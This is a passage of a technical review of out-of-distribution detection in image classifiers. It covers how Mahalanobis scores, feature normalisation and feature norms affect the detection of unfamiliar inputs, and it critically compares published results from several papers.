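Because of the factor Q⁻¹, a deviation adds more to D in directions where familiar representations vary little. If two entries are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to D in the first entry and 4 in the second.

The score is based on the assumptions that the representations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. If both hold, a larger D means a lower density under the nearest class. The second assumption is partly a practical necessity. For a network with 1,024-dimensional representations, a covariance matrix has 524,800 free entries, and an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images from which to estimate them.

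Before 2025 the score had a mixed record. On NINCO, a collection of photographs that researchers checked by hand to exclude ImageNet classes, its FPR95 was 31.3% with one vision transformer and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, a transformer that classifies ImageNet more accurately.

### Norms that vary too much

If the representations of a class were Gaussian, their norms would be nearly constant in high dimensions. Let λ_i be the variance along the i-th principal direction of Q, and μ_i the component of the class mean in that direction. The squared norm r² then has mean Σ_i (λ_i + μ_i²) and variance Σ_i (2λ_i² + 4λ_i μ_i²). Both sums grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, so the standard deviation of r² grows only with the square root of that number.

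For example, if the features have 1,024 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each and the class mean has norm 32, r² averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78. The norm is therefore about 45 and typically varies by only 2%. With 4 dimensions and a class mean of norm 2, it would vary by about 30%.

Real covariance matrices have a few large variances and many small ones, which weakens this effect. Müller and Hein therefore drew samples from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B and compared their norms with those of the real features. The samples' norms varied little within a class, while the real norms had heavy tails and their averages differed more between classes.

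The excess variation between classes is evidence that the classes do not share a covariance. For any distribution, a class's average r² equals ‖μ_c‖² plus its total variance. The simulation used the real class means, so if the real averages of r² differ more than the simulated ones, the total variances must differ too.

To measure how badly the shared covariance fits, Müller and Hein compare it with the covariance Q_c of each class. They compute A = Q^(−1/2)(Q_c − Q)Q^(−1/2), which contains the relative differences in variance, and average (vᵀAv)² over all unit vectors v. The result is

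(2 tr(A²) + (tr A)²) / (d(d + 2)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. They then average over classes. The variance deviation is 0 if all classes have the same covariance, and 0.25 if every class has variances 50% above or below the shared ones. For SwinV2-B it was 0.26.

### Short representations look familiar

Differences in norm between classes can hide unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions have the same angular spread, but one class's representations are twice as long. The long class then has four times the variance in each dimension, say 4 against 1, and the shared variance is 2.5. The average D is 40 in the short class and 160 in the long one. For 95% of familiar inputs to pass, the threshold has to be about 190.

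An unfamiliar input near the short class might have a squared deviation twice as large as is typical for that class. Its D would be 80, well below the threshold, so the detector would accept it. If normalising gave both classes the same variance, the average D would be 100 in each and the threshold about 124. The unfamiliar input's D would then be 200, and the detector would flag it.

For SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein found a clear correlation between norm and D among both familiar and unfamiliar images. To test whether the norm itself was responsible, they multiplied the representations of the NINCO images by a constant a and left the familiar ones unchanged. The detector flagged all the NINCO images at a = 2 and accepted all of them as familiar at about a = 0.5.

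They also all passed at a = 0, where every representation is the zero vector and contains no information about the image. Expanding the distance to class c shows what this implies:

a² zᵀQ⁻¹z − 2a zᵀQ⁻¹μ_c + μ_cᵀQ⁻¹μ_c.

At a = 0, only the last term remains, which is the distance from the origin to the class mean. This distance must be below the threshold for at least one class, so the origin is closer to that class mean than some familiar images are to their nearest class mean. This would not happen if the classes were compact Gaussians well away from the origin.

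The rescaling test measures how the score responds to length, but not how long the representations of unfamiliar images usually are. In most of the networks that Müller and Hein examined, NINCO photographs often had longer representations than ImageNet photographs, contrary to the common finding that familiar inputs have larger norms. The score can still miss NINCO photographs with short representations. Noise and single-colour images tended to have short representations, probably because they activate few features, and the Mahalanobis score often failed to flag them.

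### Normalising first

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every training and test representation by its norm before computing means, covariance and distances. The table shows the variance deviation and the average FPR95, in per cent, on the five OOD collections of the OpenOOD benchmark. The models in the last four rows are transformers of the same size (ViT-B/16) trained in different ways.

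| Network | Deviation before | Deviation after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 43.2 | 28.1 |
| ViT-B/16, miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 47.1 | 30.4 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7 | 28.3 |

Normalising also brought the distribution closer to a Gaussian in the directions that Müller and Hein checked. But the fit of the covariance explains only part of the improvement. ConvNeXtV2-B had a low FPR95 before normalising, despite its large deviation. The miil network improved by almost 17 points, although its deviation fell by only 0.03.

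For SwinV2-B, the familiar images that the detector wrongly flagged as unfamiliar came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalising and 728 afterwards. If every familiar image were equally likely to be flagged, they would come from a little over 900 classes, so the errors are still concentrated in some classes.

Average FPR95 fell on every group of tests.

| Familiar data and OOD images | Networks | Unnormalised | Normalised |
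|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all five collections | 44 | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| ImageNet, two similar collections (near) | 44 | 62.5 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet, three less similar ones (far) | 44 | 29.1 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 52.5 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 33.8 | 24.5 |

The average gain on ImageNet is 7.6 points, but it would be about 6.6 without one network, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. A detector that guesses at random has an FPR95 of 95%, so the unnormalised score was useless for that network. Müller and Hein describe the gains on CIFAR-100 as smaller than on ImageNet, but their averages don't support this. Even with normalising, more than half of the unfamiliar images in the near collections are classified as familiar.

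They also used 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as noise, and counted a set as failed if at least 10% of its images passed as familiar. For SwinV2-B, failures fell from 10 to 0. Over the 39 networks with published results, the average fell from 9.1 to 3.3, but 20 networks still failed at least one set. One version of ConvNeXt-B, trained only on the standard ImageNet images, went from 16 failures to 15. Short representations therefore can't be the only reason such images pass.

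### The three networks that got worse

Normalising raised average FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3% for ViT-B/16 with augreg training, from 21.0% to 23.9% for the larger ViT-L/16 with the same training, and from 49.5% to 52.0% for a ResNet-50.

Augreg is a tuned combination of image alterations and regularisation. The feature norms of the two transformers trained with it varied little and had no visible correlation with the Mahalanobis score, so normalising had nothing to correct. The augreg2 network started from the same pretrained parameters as the ViT-B/16, but its final training was different. Its norms were irregular, and normalising helped it a lot. These two networks have the same architecture, so the regularity of the norms must depend on the details of training.

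Regular norms explain why normalising didn't help the augreg networks, but not why it harmed them. One possibility, which Müller and Hein did not test, is that when familiar inputs all have similar norms, an unusual norm is a sign of an unfamiliar input, and normalising discards that information.

Their explanation doesn't cover the ResNet-50, whose small average loss combines a large gain on the near collections with a large loss on the far ones. The FPR95 figures in the table show a milder form of the same pattern in two deeper ResNets.

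| Network | Near, before | Near, after | Far, before | Far, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.5 | 65.4 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 73.1 | 58.7 | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 71.3 | 55.5 | 26.5 | 26.9 |

None of these three networks failed any synthetic test before normalisation, so short representations were not causing the problem they caused in SwinV2-B. The norm may have helped separate very different images from familiar ones while interfering with the finer distinctions needed for the near collections.

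### Why the angle alone is not enough

Other detectors also use normalised representations. Sun and colleagues introduced nearest-neighbour detection in 2022. It measures the distance from a test representation to its K-th nearest neighbour among the training representations, which for unit vectors is equivalent to measuring the angle. The cosine score is simpler. It compares the representation with one vector per class and takes the highest cosine.

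On NINCO, the average FPR95 over the 44 networks was as follows.

| Score | Normalised? | Uses covariance? | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | yes | yes | 42.9 |
| Plain cosine | yes | no | 53.1 |
| Mahalanobis | no | yes | 53.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | yes | no | 61.5 |

Plain cosine, which discards the norm and ignores the covariance, gives about the same result as keeping both. Discarding the norm but using the covariance gives a large improvement.

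Classes don't spread equally in all directions. Suppose the members of a class typically lie 10° from the mean in one direction and 2° in another. An input 10° from the mean has a cosine similarity of 0.985 to it in either direction. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1 in the first direction and about 25 in the second, where such a deviation is very unusual.

The nearest-neighbour result may understate how well that method can perform. Müller and Hein set K to 1,000, as the method's inventors did. That is most of the images in an ImageNet class, so the score can't reflect finer structure within a class.

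The covariance matters less when training has already made the classes compact. For the contrastively trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, average FPR95 over the five collections was 47.0% with nearest neighbours and 44.5% with Mahalanobis++, a gap of 2.5 points, compared with an average gap of 14 points over all 44 networks. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, another contrastively trained ResNet-50 got 19.5% with nearest neighbours and 18.6% with Mahalanobis++.

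### Training for detection on the hypersphere

Some methods train the network for angular detection. CIDER (Ming et al., 2023) trains it much as HYPO does, with a loss that pushes the classes apart, and then detects unfamiliar inputs with nearest neighbours. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends hyperspherical detection to time series, using the von Mises-Fisher model from the first section. That model assumes round classes, so it has no counterpart to the covariance matrix and works best if training makes the classes round.

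Another method, SSD+, combines contrastive training with a Mahalanobis score on normalised representations. Müller and Hein report an FPR95 of about 66% for a ResNet-50 trained this way, compared with 18.4% for a large ConvNeXtV2 with Mahalanobis++. They argue that this favours post-hoc detection, because it can use the best available network. This is a fair practical argument, but the two networks differ too much in architecture and pretraining for the comparison to show which detection method is better.

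### Density estimation on normalised features

A Gaussian with a shared covariance is a rigid model, and a more flexible one might fit real representations better. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, used a neural network to estimate the density of the representations. A normalising flow is an invertible network f that maps its input to a vector with a simple distribution q, usually a standard Gaussian. (The name has nothing to do with dividing by the norm.) The density of the input then follows from the change-of-variables formula,

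p(z) = q(f(z)) |det(∂f/∂z)|,

where the determinant accounts for how much f stretches or compresses space around z. The detector flags inputs with a low density. It needs no class labels.

Cook and colleagues argue that the norm interferes with this estimate. A clear photograph of a cat may have an unusually long representation, and the flow would give it a low density even though cats are familiar. Cook and colleagues trained flows on raw and normalised representations from two ImageNet classifiers. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with ReAct for comparison. ReAct caps the largest activations and computes a confidence score from the resulting class scores.

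| Network and OOD images | Flow, unnormalised | Flow, normalised | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Textures | 86.95 | 98.20 | 90.44 |
| ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 49.78 | 81.75 | 96.43 |
| ResNet-50, SUN | 60.21 | 78.61 | 94.42 |
| ResNet-50, Places | 58.89 | 72.46 | 91.93 |
| Swin-T, Textures | 87.87 | 92.94 | 85.48 |
| Swin-T, iNaturalist | 89.27 | 92.15 | 90.01 |
| Swin-T, SUN | 82.27 | 81.96 | 81.50 |
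| Swin-T, Places | 79.56 | 77.02 | 79.28 |

Normalising raises AUROC in six of the eight comparisons, often by a wide margin, and slightly lowers it for Swin-T on the two collections of scenes. The flow on normalised representations is the best of the three on Textures, but for the ResNet-50 it is far behind ReAct on the other collections. Normalising improves this ResNet-50's result on Textures, a far collection, whereas it made Müller and Hein's ResNet-50 worse on the far collections overall. The two studies used different trained versions of the network and different scores, so the effect of normalising doesn't depend on the architecture alone.

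The flow also worked best with very little training. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, AUROC fell from 96.1% near the start of training to 84.4% after 999 more passes through the data. As training continued, the flow assigned higher density to the unfamiliar images as well. This may be partly because unit vectors lie on a hypersphere, a surface with zero volume. A flow can keep raising the density of its training vectors by concentrating density around that surface, and unfamiliar unit vectors lie on it too.

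Cook and colleagues stopped training after one pass in all their main experiments. They describe the method as needing no OOD data, but they discovered the benefit of stopping early by tracking performance on OOD test sets. A user without such data would have to assume that one pass is also right for a new network.

They then applied the method to 80 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, with Textures as the OOD images. AUROC was higher for networks in which images of the same class had a high average cosine similarity (correlation 0.72). It was lower for networks that spread their representations more evenly over the hypersphere (correlation −0.68), although those networks tended to classify more accurately (correlation 0.50). The uniformity that Wang and Isola recommend for learning good representations may therefore make this kind of detection harder. If familiar images cover most of the hypersphere,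 they leave few empty regions where an unfamiliar image could stand out.

### Results across kinds of network

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares 22 scores on VGG-13 convolutional networks without pretraining and on fine-tuned versions of a pretrained vision transformer. Most of the trained networks came from an earlier project, FD-Shifts. The familiar data came from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The main measure, AUGRC, is an average error over all possible thresholds, and lower is better.

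Mahalanobis++ did better than the unnormalised score in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformers, but it was rarely among the best scores. On VGG-13, CTM, a cosine score based on class means, was among the three scores that were most often best under all three training methods, whereas the plain cosine did poorly on NINCO. The VGG-13 networks were close to neural collapse, so there was less variation within classes for a covariance matrix to describe. On the fine-tuned transformers, which were far from collapse, most of the best scores measured how much of a representation lies outside the main directions of the training data.

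Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested 47 ImageNet networks on eight OOD collections, and their results largely confirm Müller and Hein's main result. Mahalanobis++ did better than the unnormalised score in 83% of the 376 combinations of network and collection. It ranked first in 34% of them, more often than any other score, while the unnormalised score ranked first in 6%.

But NNGuide was a safer choice than Mahalanobis++. It multiplies a nearest-neighbour score on normalised representations by a confidence score that is computed from the class scores and usually grows with the norm. In thousandths of AUGRC, NNGuide's error was on average 4.6 above that of the best score for each combination, compared with 7.2 for Mahalanobis++ and 16.0 for the unnormalised score. Mahalanobis++ was the best single choice for the ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT-B/16 networks, but not for the 16 versions of ResNet-50,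 the architecture for which Müller and Hein's results were also mixed.

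## When the norm carries useful information

NNGuide's strong results suggest that an angular detector can benefit from some information about the norm. Researchers have often found that familiar inputs have longer representations than unfamiliar ones. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) propose that this happens because the norm measures the confidence of a classifier hidden inside the layer. Another possible reason is that cross-entropy training lengthens the representations of training examples, but they observed the same gap in a network whose norms shrank during training because of weight decay.

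### The hidden classifier

The theorem concerns the ℓ1 norm ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z. Here z is the representation of an input at some layer of a ReLU network without biases. For any one input, the later layers act on z like a single matrix C, so the class scores are Cz. The hidden classifier replaces every entry of C with its sign, +1 or −1. If b_k is the resulting row for class k, the classifier gives that class the score b_k·z, which adds the entries of z that have positive weights for the class and subtracts those that have negative weights.

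Since no entry can add more than its own size,

b_k·z ≤ ‖z‖₁,

and the two sides are equal if every active (non-zero) entry counts for class k. Park and colleagues prove that the norm approaches the hidden score of the correct class if training aligns the representation closely enough with that class's row of C. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between the two shrank during training.

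Suppose the signs are (+1, −1, +1, −1) for dogs and the reverse for cats. A dog with the representation (3, 0, 2, 0) gets a dog score of 5, which is also its ℓ1 norm. An unfamiliar object with (2, 2, 1, 1) gets a score of 0 for both classes, but its norm is 6. Low hidden confidence therefore doesn't guarantee a small norm. Park and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs have smaller norms. This requires norm and confidence to match closely for unfamiliar inputs too, but training only encourages that match for familiar ones.

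Their experiments support the general idea better than the theorem does. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of labels. When every image had the same label, the norm did not separate familiar from unfamiliar images. With random labels, it separated unfamiliar images from the training images, but not from new CIFAR-10 images. It separated them from new CIFAR-10 images as well when the network was trained with the true labels or to recognise altered copies of each image. So the norm can detect unfamiliar inputs without class labels, provided the training task groups images that really are alike.

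### The negative-aware norm

A ReLU sets an entry to zero whether the evidence against it is weak or strong, so the ℓ1 norm gives no credit for entries that are correctly switched off. Park and colleagues' negative-aware norm (NAN) corrects for this by dividing by the number of active entries, ‖z‖₀:

NAN(z) = ‖z‖₁ / ‖z‖₀.

This is the average size of the active entries. In the example it is 2.5 for the dog and 1.5 for the unfamiliar object, so the dog now has the higher score. The table gives percentages averaged over several OOD collections.

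| Network and familiar data | AUROC, ℓ1 norm | AUROC, NAN | FPR95, ℓ1 norm | FPR95, NAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.40 | 94.90 | 43.00 | 30.10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 57.99 | 92.32 | 95.22 | 31.59 |

On ImageNet, the ℓ1 norm is close to useless, and nearly all of NAN's success comes from the count of active entries. That count depends only on the direction of the representation, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change which entries are zero. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence for keeping the length.

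It doesn't show how well the Euclidean norm would do either. If k entries are active and all have size v, the ℓ1 norm is kv, the Euclidean norm is v√k and NAN is v. The Euclidean norm therefore grows with the number of active entries, but more slowly than the ℓ1 norm, while NAN stays the same.

On ImageNet, NAN had a lower average FPR95 than the eight other scores compared, the best of which averaged 37.04%. On photographs of textures, its FPR95 was 43.46%, much worse than the 11.63% for SSD, which measures distance to clusters of training representations. Combining the two scores by dividing the SSD distance by NAN lowered average FPR95 from 42.92% to 27.51%.

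### Normalising in training but not in scoring

Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, in *T2FNorm*, normalise representations during training and classification, but use the original norm to decide whether an input is familiar. If W is the matrix of class weights and b the vector of biases, the training loss is the cross-entropy of the scores

W z/(τr) + b, with τ = 0.1.

The class weights can have any length, unlike those of a cosine classifier. To detect unfamiliar inputs, the method omits the division by r, computes Wz/τ + b and takes the highest softmax probability.

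The loss depends only on the direction of z, so the network can no longer reduce it by lengthening the representation of an easy example and has to improve its direction instead.

Regmi and colleagues measured the average norms of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column averages the ratio over five runs.

| Training | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
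| Logit normalisation | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

Suppose there are ten classes and no biases, and that a normalised representation gives the top class a logit 8 higher than each of the others. The softmax probability of that class is then 0.997. At a norm of 0.9, the lead falls to 7.2 and the probability to 0.99. At a norm of 0.15, the lead is 1.2 and the probability 0.27. An unfamiliar image with a small norm can therefore get a low probability even when its direction closely matches a class.

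Normalising at the scoring stage as well would discard this difference. Doing so with the same trained network raised FPR95 from 19.7% to 48.66%, not far below the 53.4% from ordinary training. This is the most direct evidence in favour of the raw norm, because only the scoring changed. T2FNorm helped less with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, lowering FPR95 from 78.9% to 68.2%.

It is less clear why the gap in norms becomes so large. Regmi and colleagues argue that training teaches the network to respond to features of the familiar classes, which unfamiliar images lack. But that is also true of ordinary training, where the ratio was only 1.13. Removing the reward for length probably helps by stopping the network from amplifying every response that makes it more confident. However, the loss doesn't directly shorten the representations of unfamiliar images, because training includes no such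 images. It also doesn't fix the norms of familiar images near 1, because multiplying every representation by 5 would leave the loss unchanged.

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) connect L2 normalisation with neural collapse in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Collapse could make the norm more useful, because the feature norms of familiar inputs overlap less with the smaller norms of unfamiliar inputs when they are nearly equal to each other.

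### Logit normalisation

Logit normalisation, the method of Wei and colleagues from the first section, normalises the vector of class scores s instead of the representation. Its loss is

L = −log( exp(s_y/(τ‖s‖)) / Σ_c exp(s_c/(τ‖s‖)) ).

Lengthening s can't reduce this loss, and the detector again uses the unnormalised scores. Regmi and colleagues compared this method with T2FNorm, scoring familiarity by either the highest softmax probability or the energy score, log Σ_c exp(s_c), which depends more directly on the size of the scores. The table gives FPR95 in per cent with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

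| Network and score | Ordinary | Logit normalisation | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, highest probability | 53.4 | 22.1 | 19.7 |
| DenseNet, highest probability | 48.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-18, energy | 37.7 | 37.0 | 17.9 |
| DenseNet, energy | 30.3 | 73.9 | 20.0 |

Logit normalisation works well when the score is the highest probability but fails badly with the energy score on the DenseNet. Regmi and colleagues trace its weaknesses to the last layer. In their ResNet-18, the positive class weights averaged 0.032 under logit normalisation and 0.283 under T2FNorm, so each class depended less clearly on particular entries of the representation under logit normalisation.

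Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* that logit normalisation causes feature collapse, which usually means that representations lose much of their variation. In neural collapse, by contrast, the classes stay well separated. Their extension, ELogitNorm, adds a loss term that accounts for distances between features. They report that it improves detection with a wide range of scores and makes the network's confidence more accurate, while maintaining classification accuracy.

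### Combining the norm with a distance

Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, train a cosine classifier and then divide the norm by a Mahalanobis distance:

score = r / M.

M is the product of the distances from several blocks of the network. The method normalises the last layer's representation before computing the distance, so the score uses both the direction and the length of that representation.

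One argument that the feature norm r should be proportional to the probability that an input is familiar relies on matching the denominators of two fractions. The cosine has r in its denominator, and the probability of a class given that the input is familiar has the probability of familiarity in its denominator. But equal fractions can have different denominators, as 1/2 and 2/4 do, so the proportionality doesn't follow. The cosine loss also doesn't depend on r, so it can't fit r to a probability.

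The observations are more persuasive. When Noh and colleagues blended CIFAR-10 photographs with house numbers, the norm fell as the share of the house-number image rose. The combined score also did very well on a DenseNet, with an average FPR95 of 1.5% when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and 9.0% when CIFAR-100 was, compared with 14.9% and 25.0% for an earlier Mahalanobis detector. But that detector used ordinary training, and Noh and colleagues don't compare their full score with the same distance without r, so the norm's contribution is unknown.

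Cosine training can also produce a good detector without using the norm. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) scores inputs by cosine similarity. On one set of cropped TinyImageNet photographs, its AUROC was 98.89%, compared with 94.90% for the softmax confidence of a standard network.

### Unknown steps in surgery

In *OSSAR*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the recognition of surgical actions in video, including actions absent from training. Their method gives each class a reciprocal point, which represents everything outside the class. Training moves the class away from this point, and a margin term limits how far.

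On videos of needle passing, with five known and three unknown actions, AUROC for detecting the unknown ones was 60.27% with a Euclidean distance in the margin term and 55.57% with an angular one. Accuracy on the known actions was also lower with the angular version, at 62.57% against 64.33%. (Their discussion of this test claims the opposite, but their description of the method agrees with the numbers.)

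A likely reason is that a Euclidean limit also restricts the norm, while an angular limit lets representations become arbitrarily long. But the result is small and comes from one task on which both versions are close to chance. Both versions used an angular classification loss, and replacing it with the original distance-based loss lowered AUROC by 0.8 points on needle passing, 3.3 on knot tying and 0.5 on suturing. The study therefore supports using both kinds of distance in different parts of the loss.

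### Norm and image quality

In face recognition, the norm can also measure image quality. According to Park and colleagues, *MagFace* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) showed this. It uses one representation for both recognition and quality assessment. Other researchers found that the norm helps to reject faces of people the system doesn't know, and that it distinguishes people from the background in photographs of scenes.

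Using the norm to detect unfamiliar inputs can conflict with using it to measure image quality. If a blurred photograph of a known person has a representation with a small norm, a detector that relies on the norm may reject that person as a stranger. Similarly, if an eye clinic's new camera takes slightly blurred pictures, the detector could flag familiar diseases as unfamiliar. The clinic would want to ignore the drop in norm when classifying diseases but still use it for quality control.

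### When unfamiliar inputs have long representations

A detector based on the norm works only if unfamiliar inputs have shorter representations than familiar ones. In many large pretrained models they don't, as *Mahalanobis++* showed for NINCO. The training loss strongly affects this difference in length.

In *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Xiang (2023) trained the same architecture on CIFAR-100 with two classifiers and three losses. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. Centre loss adds a penalty on the squared distance between each representation and its class mean. The table gives average AUROC in per cent for the highest cosine, the norm, the highest class score (roughly the product of the first two) and a weighted sum of the cosine and the norm.

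| Classifier and loss | Cosine | Norm | Class score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, cross-entropy | 81.78 | 56.93 | 80.96 | 82.34 |
| Linear, focal | 81.52 | 43.85 | 80.18 | 83.14 |
| Linear, centre | 78.96 | 64.88 | 78.98 | 80.34 |
| Cosine, cross-entropy | 84.14 | 76.39 | 82.53 | 85.34 |
| Cosine, focal | 90.90 | 69.85 | 83.41 | 89.38 |
| Cosine, centre | 77.40 | 89.85 | 89.62 | 89.86 |

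The norm's score ranges from worse than chance to almost 90%, although the architecture and the images are the same. With every loss, the norm works better after training with a cosine classifier than with a linear one. Zhang and Xiang's explanation is that a linear classifier can reduce its loss by lengthening the features of easy examples instead of fitting hard ones, which spreads out the norms of familiar inputs. Centre loss makes the norms within each class more similar, and it gives the best norm scores for both classifiers.

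The choice of layer matters too. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) found that the norm in the last block of a ResNet-18 barely separated CIFAR-10 images from OOD images, while the norm in the block before it separated them well. To choose a block without OOD data, they cut training images into nine tiles, shuffled the tiles and chose the block where shuffling reduced the norm most.

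They then kept the usual class scores but replaced the last block's norm with the chosen block's norm. For the ResNet-18, this lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 29.66% to 17.59%. So even when the last layer's norm performs poorly, another layer's norm may be useful.

How well the norm detects unfamiliar inputs depends partly on architectural details such as the position of batch normalisation. With the norm alone as the score, moving batch normalisation from after each convolution to before it lowered the ResNet-18's average FPR95 from 25.67% to 21.03%. Yu and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation can produce large values for unfamiliar inputs, because it uses means and variances from familiar data, and that the skip connections then add these values to the representation. On ImageNet, their norm score was the best of six for VGG16, with an FPR95 of 27.55% against 53.53% for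 the next best, but only third for a ResNet-50.

How well the norm works also depends on the kind of unfamiliar image. With the ResNet-18, Yu and colleagues' score had an FPR95 of 7.13% on visually simple images of house numbers and 62.54% on photographs of places, which are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images. Their norm also worked well on textures, but textures were the hardest ImageNet test for the norms used by Park and colleagues and by Zhang and Xiang. Yu and colleagues measure the norm before the network averages its responses over the image, and for the ResNet-50 they use an earlier block. Simple images may activate fewer features at that stage, even if their final representation has a large norm.

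There is less evidence on the length of training. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the norm became a better detector over 200 passes through the data when the labels distinguished between images. Noh and colleagues got results similar to those of full training after only 20 passes of fine-tuning with the cosine loss. Both experiments used small networks, so they don't show whether the same training would make the norm reliable in a large pretrained model.

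### Keeping two scores

Multiplying the norm by the cosine, as an ordinary class score does, ties the influence of one to the other. Zhang and Xiang's weighted sum separates them:

score = λ cos θ + r,

where cos θ is the highest cosine with any class weight. They first divide each part by its total over the familiar data, so that their different ranges don't determine their influence, and choose λ using artificial noise images. In the table, the sum beats both of its parts in five of the six rows, though the gain is only 0.01 points in the last. With focal loss and a cosine classifier, including the much weaker norm lowers AUROC by 1.5 points.

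No single loss was best for both the cosine and the norm, so Zhang and Xiang also trained two networks with cosine classifiers, one with focal loss to supply the cosine and one with centre loss to supply the norm. They weight the two scores equally. The table shows AUROC in per cent for ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet.

| Unfamiliar images | Cosine | Norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 93.77 | 97.88 | 97.50 |
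| SUN | 89.50 | 94.49 | 94.01 |
| Places | 86.78 | 91.82 | 91.42 |
| Textures | 94.35 | 85.21 | 89.70 |
| Average | 91.10 | 92.35 | 93.16 |

The combination has the best average because it avoids the norm's poor result on textures, though it isn't the best on any one collection. It also requires twice as much training. FPR95 averages 29.79% for the combination and 30.46% for the norm alone, so a user with limited resources could train only the second network.

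A system could also report the norm and the cosine separately. At the eye clinic, a short representation with a high cosine might mean a poor photograph of a familiar disease, so the clinic could take another picture. A long representation with a low cosine might mean a clear photograph of something the network never learned, so a doctor should look at it. The clinic would first have to check that its network's norms behave this way on both kinds of photograph.

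## When the direction changes or is measured badly

At the eye clinic, a low cosine points to an unfamiliar disease only if the new camera leaves the directions of the representations alone. Suppose the camera changes every representation z to

z′ = a z + b,

where a is a positive number and b is a fixed vector, the offset. If b is zero, z′ points the same way as z, and normalising removes the change completely. This is a simple case of the angular invariance that Jin and colleagues assume.

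If b isn't zero, it usually turns the representation. Split b into a part along z, with signed length b₁, and a part at right angles to z, with length b₂. As long as ar + b₁ is positive, the angle φ between z and z′ satisfies

tan φ = b₂ / (a r + b₁).

With a = 1, an offset of length 1 turns a perpendicular vector of length 4 by 14° and a perpendicular vector of length 1 by 45°. If the camera also halves the contrast, so that a = 0.5, the same offset turns the vector of length 4 by 27°. A loss of contrast that would be harmless by itself therefore makes an offset more harmful.

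The turn can change the predicted class. Suppose the prototypes of classes A and B point along the first and second axes, and a representation is 30° from A. At length 4, the representation is (3.46, 2.00), and the offset (0, 1) moves it to (3.46, 3.00), which is still closer to A (41°) than to B (49°). At length 1, it is (0.87, 0.50), and the same offset moves it to (0.87, 1.50), which is closer to B (30°) than to A (60°).

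When the prototypes also come from the new domain, they have the same offset as the inputs, so b cancels in every difference and ‖z′ − y′‖ = a‖z − y‖. The nearest prototype by Euclidean distance stays the same, but the nearest by angle may change. A shared offset can also reduce the angles between vectors. For example, two perpendicular unit vectors are only 26° apart after a shared offset of length 3 that is perpendicular to both.

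### Noise and short representations

Noise acts like an offset that differs from one input to the next. Suppose each of the d entries of z receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Only one of the d directions lies along z, so the part of the noise at right angles to z has a length of about σ√(d − 1), and the typical angle is

φ ≈ arctan( σ√(d − 1) / r ).

With 512 dimensions and σ = 0.1, the perpendicular part of the noise has a length of about 2.3. The table shows how it affects a representation that starts 30° from the prototype of class A and 60° from the prototype of class B. The two prototypes are at right angles.

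| Norm before noise | Typical rotation | Typical cosine with A | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29° | 0.75 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 66° | 0.35 | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 84° | 0.10 | 26% |

In 512 dimensions, nearly all of a 66° rotation goes in directions that favour neither class. Both cosines shrink by about the same factor, and the cosine for A usually stays larger. Errors become common only when the representation's norm is very small.

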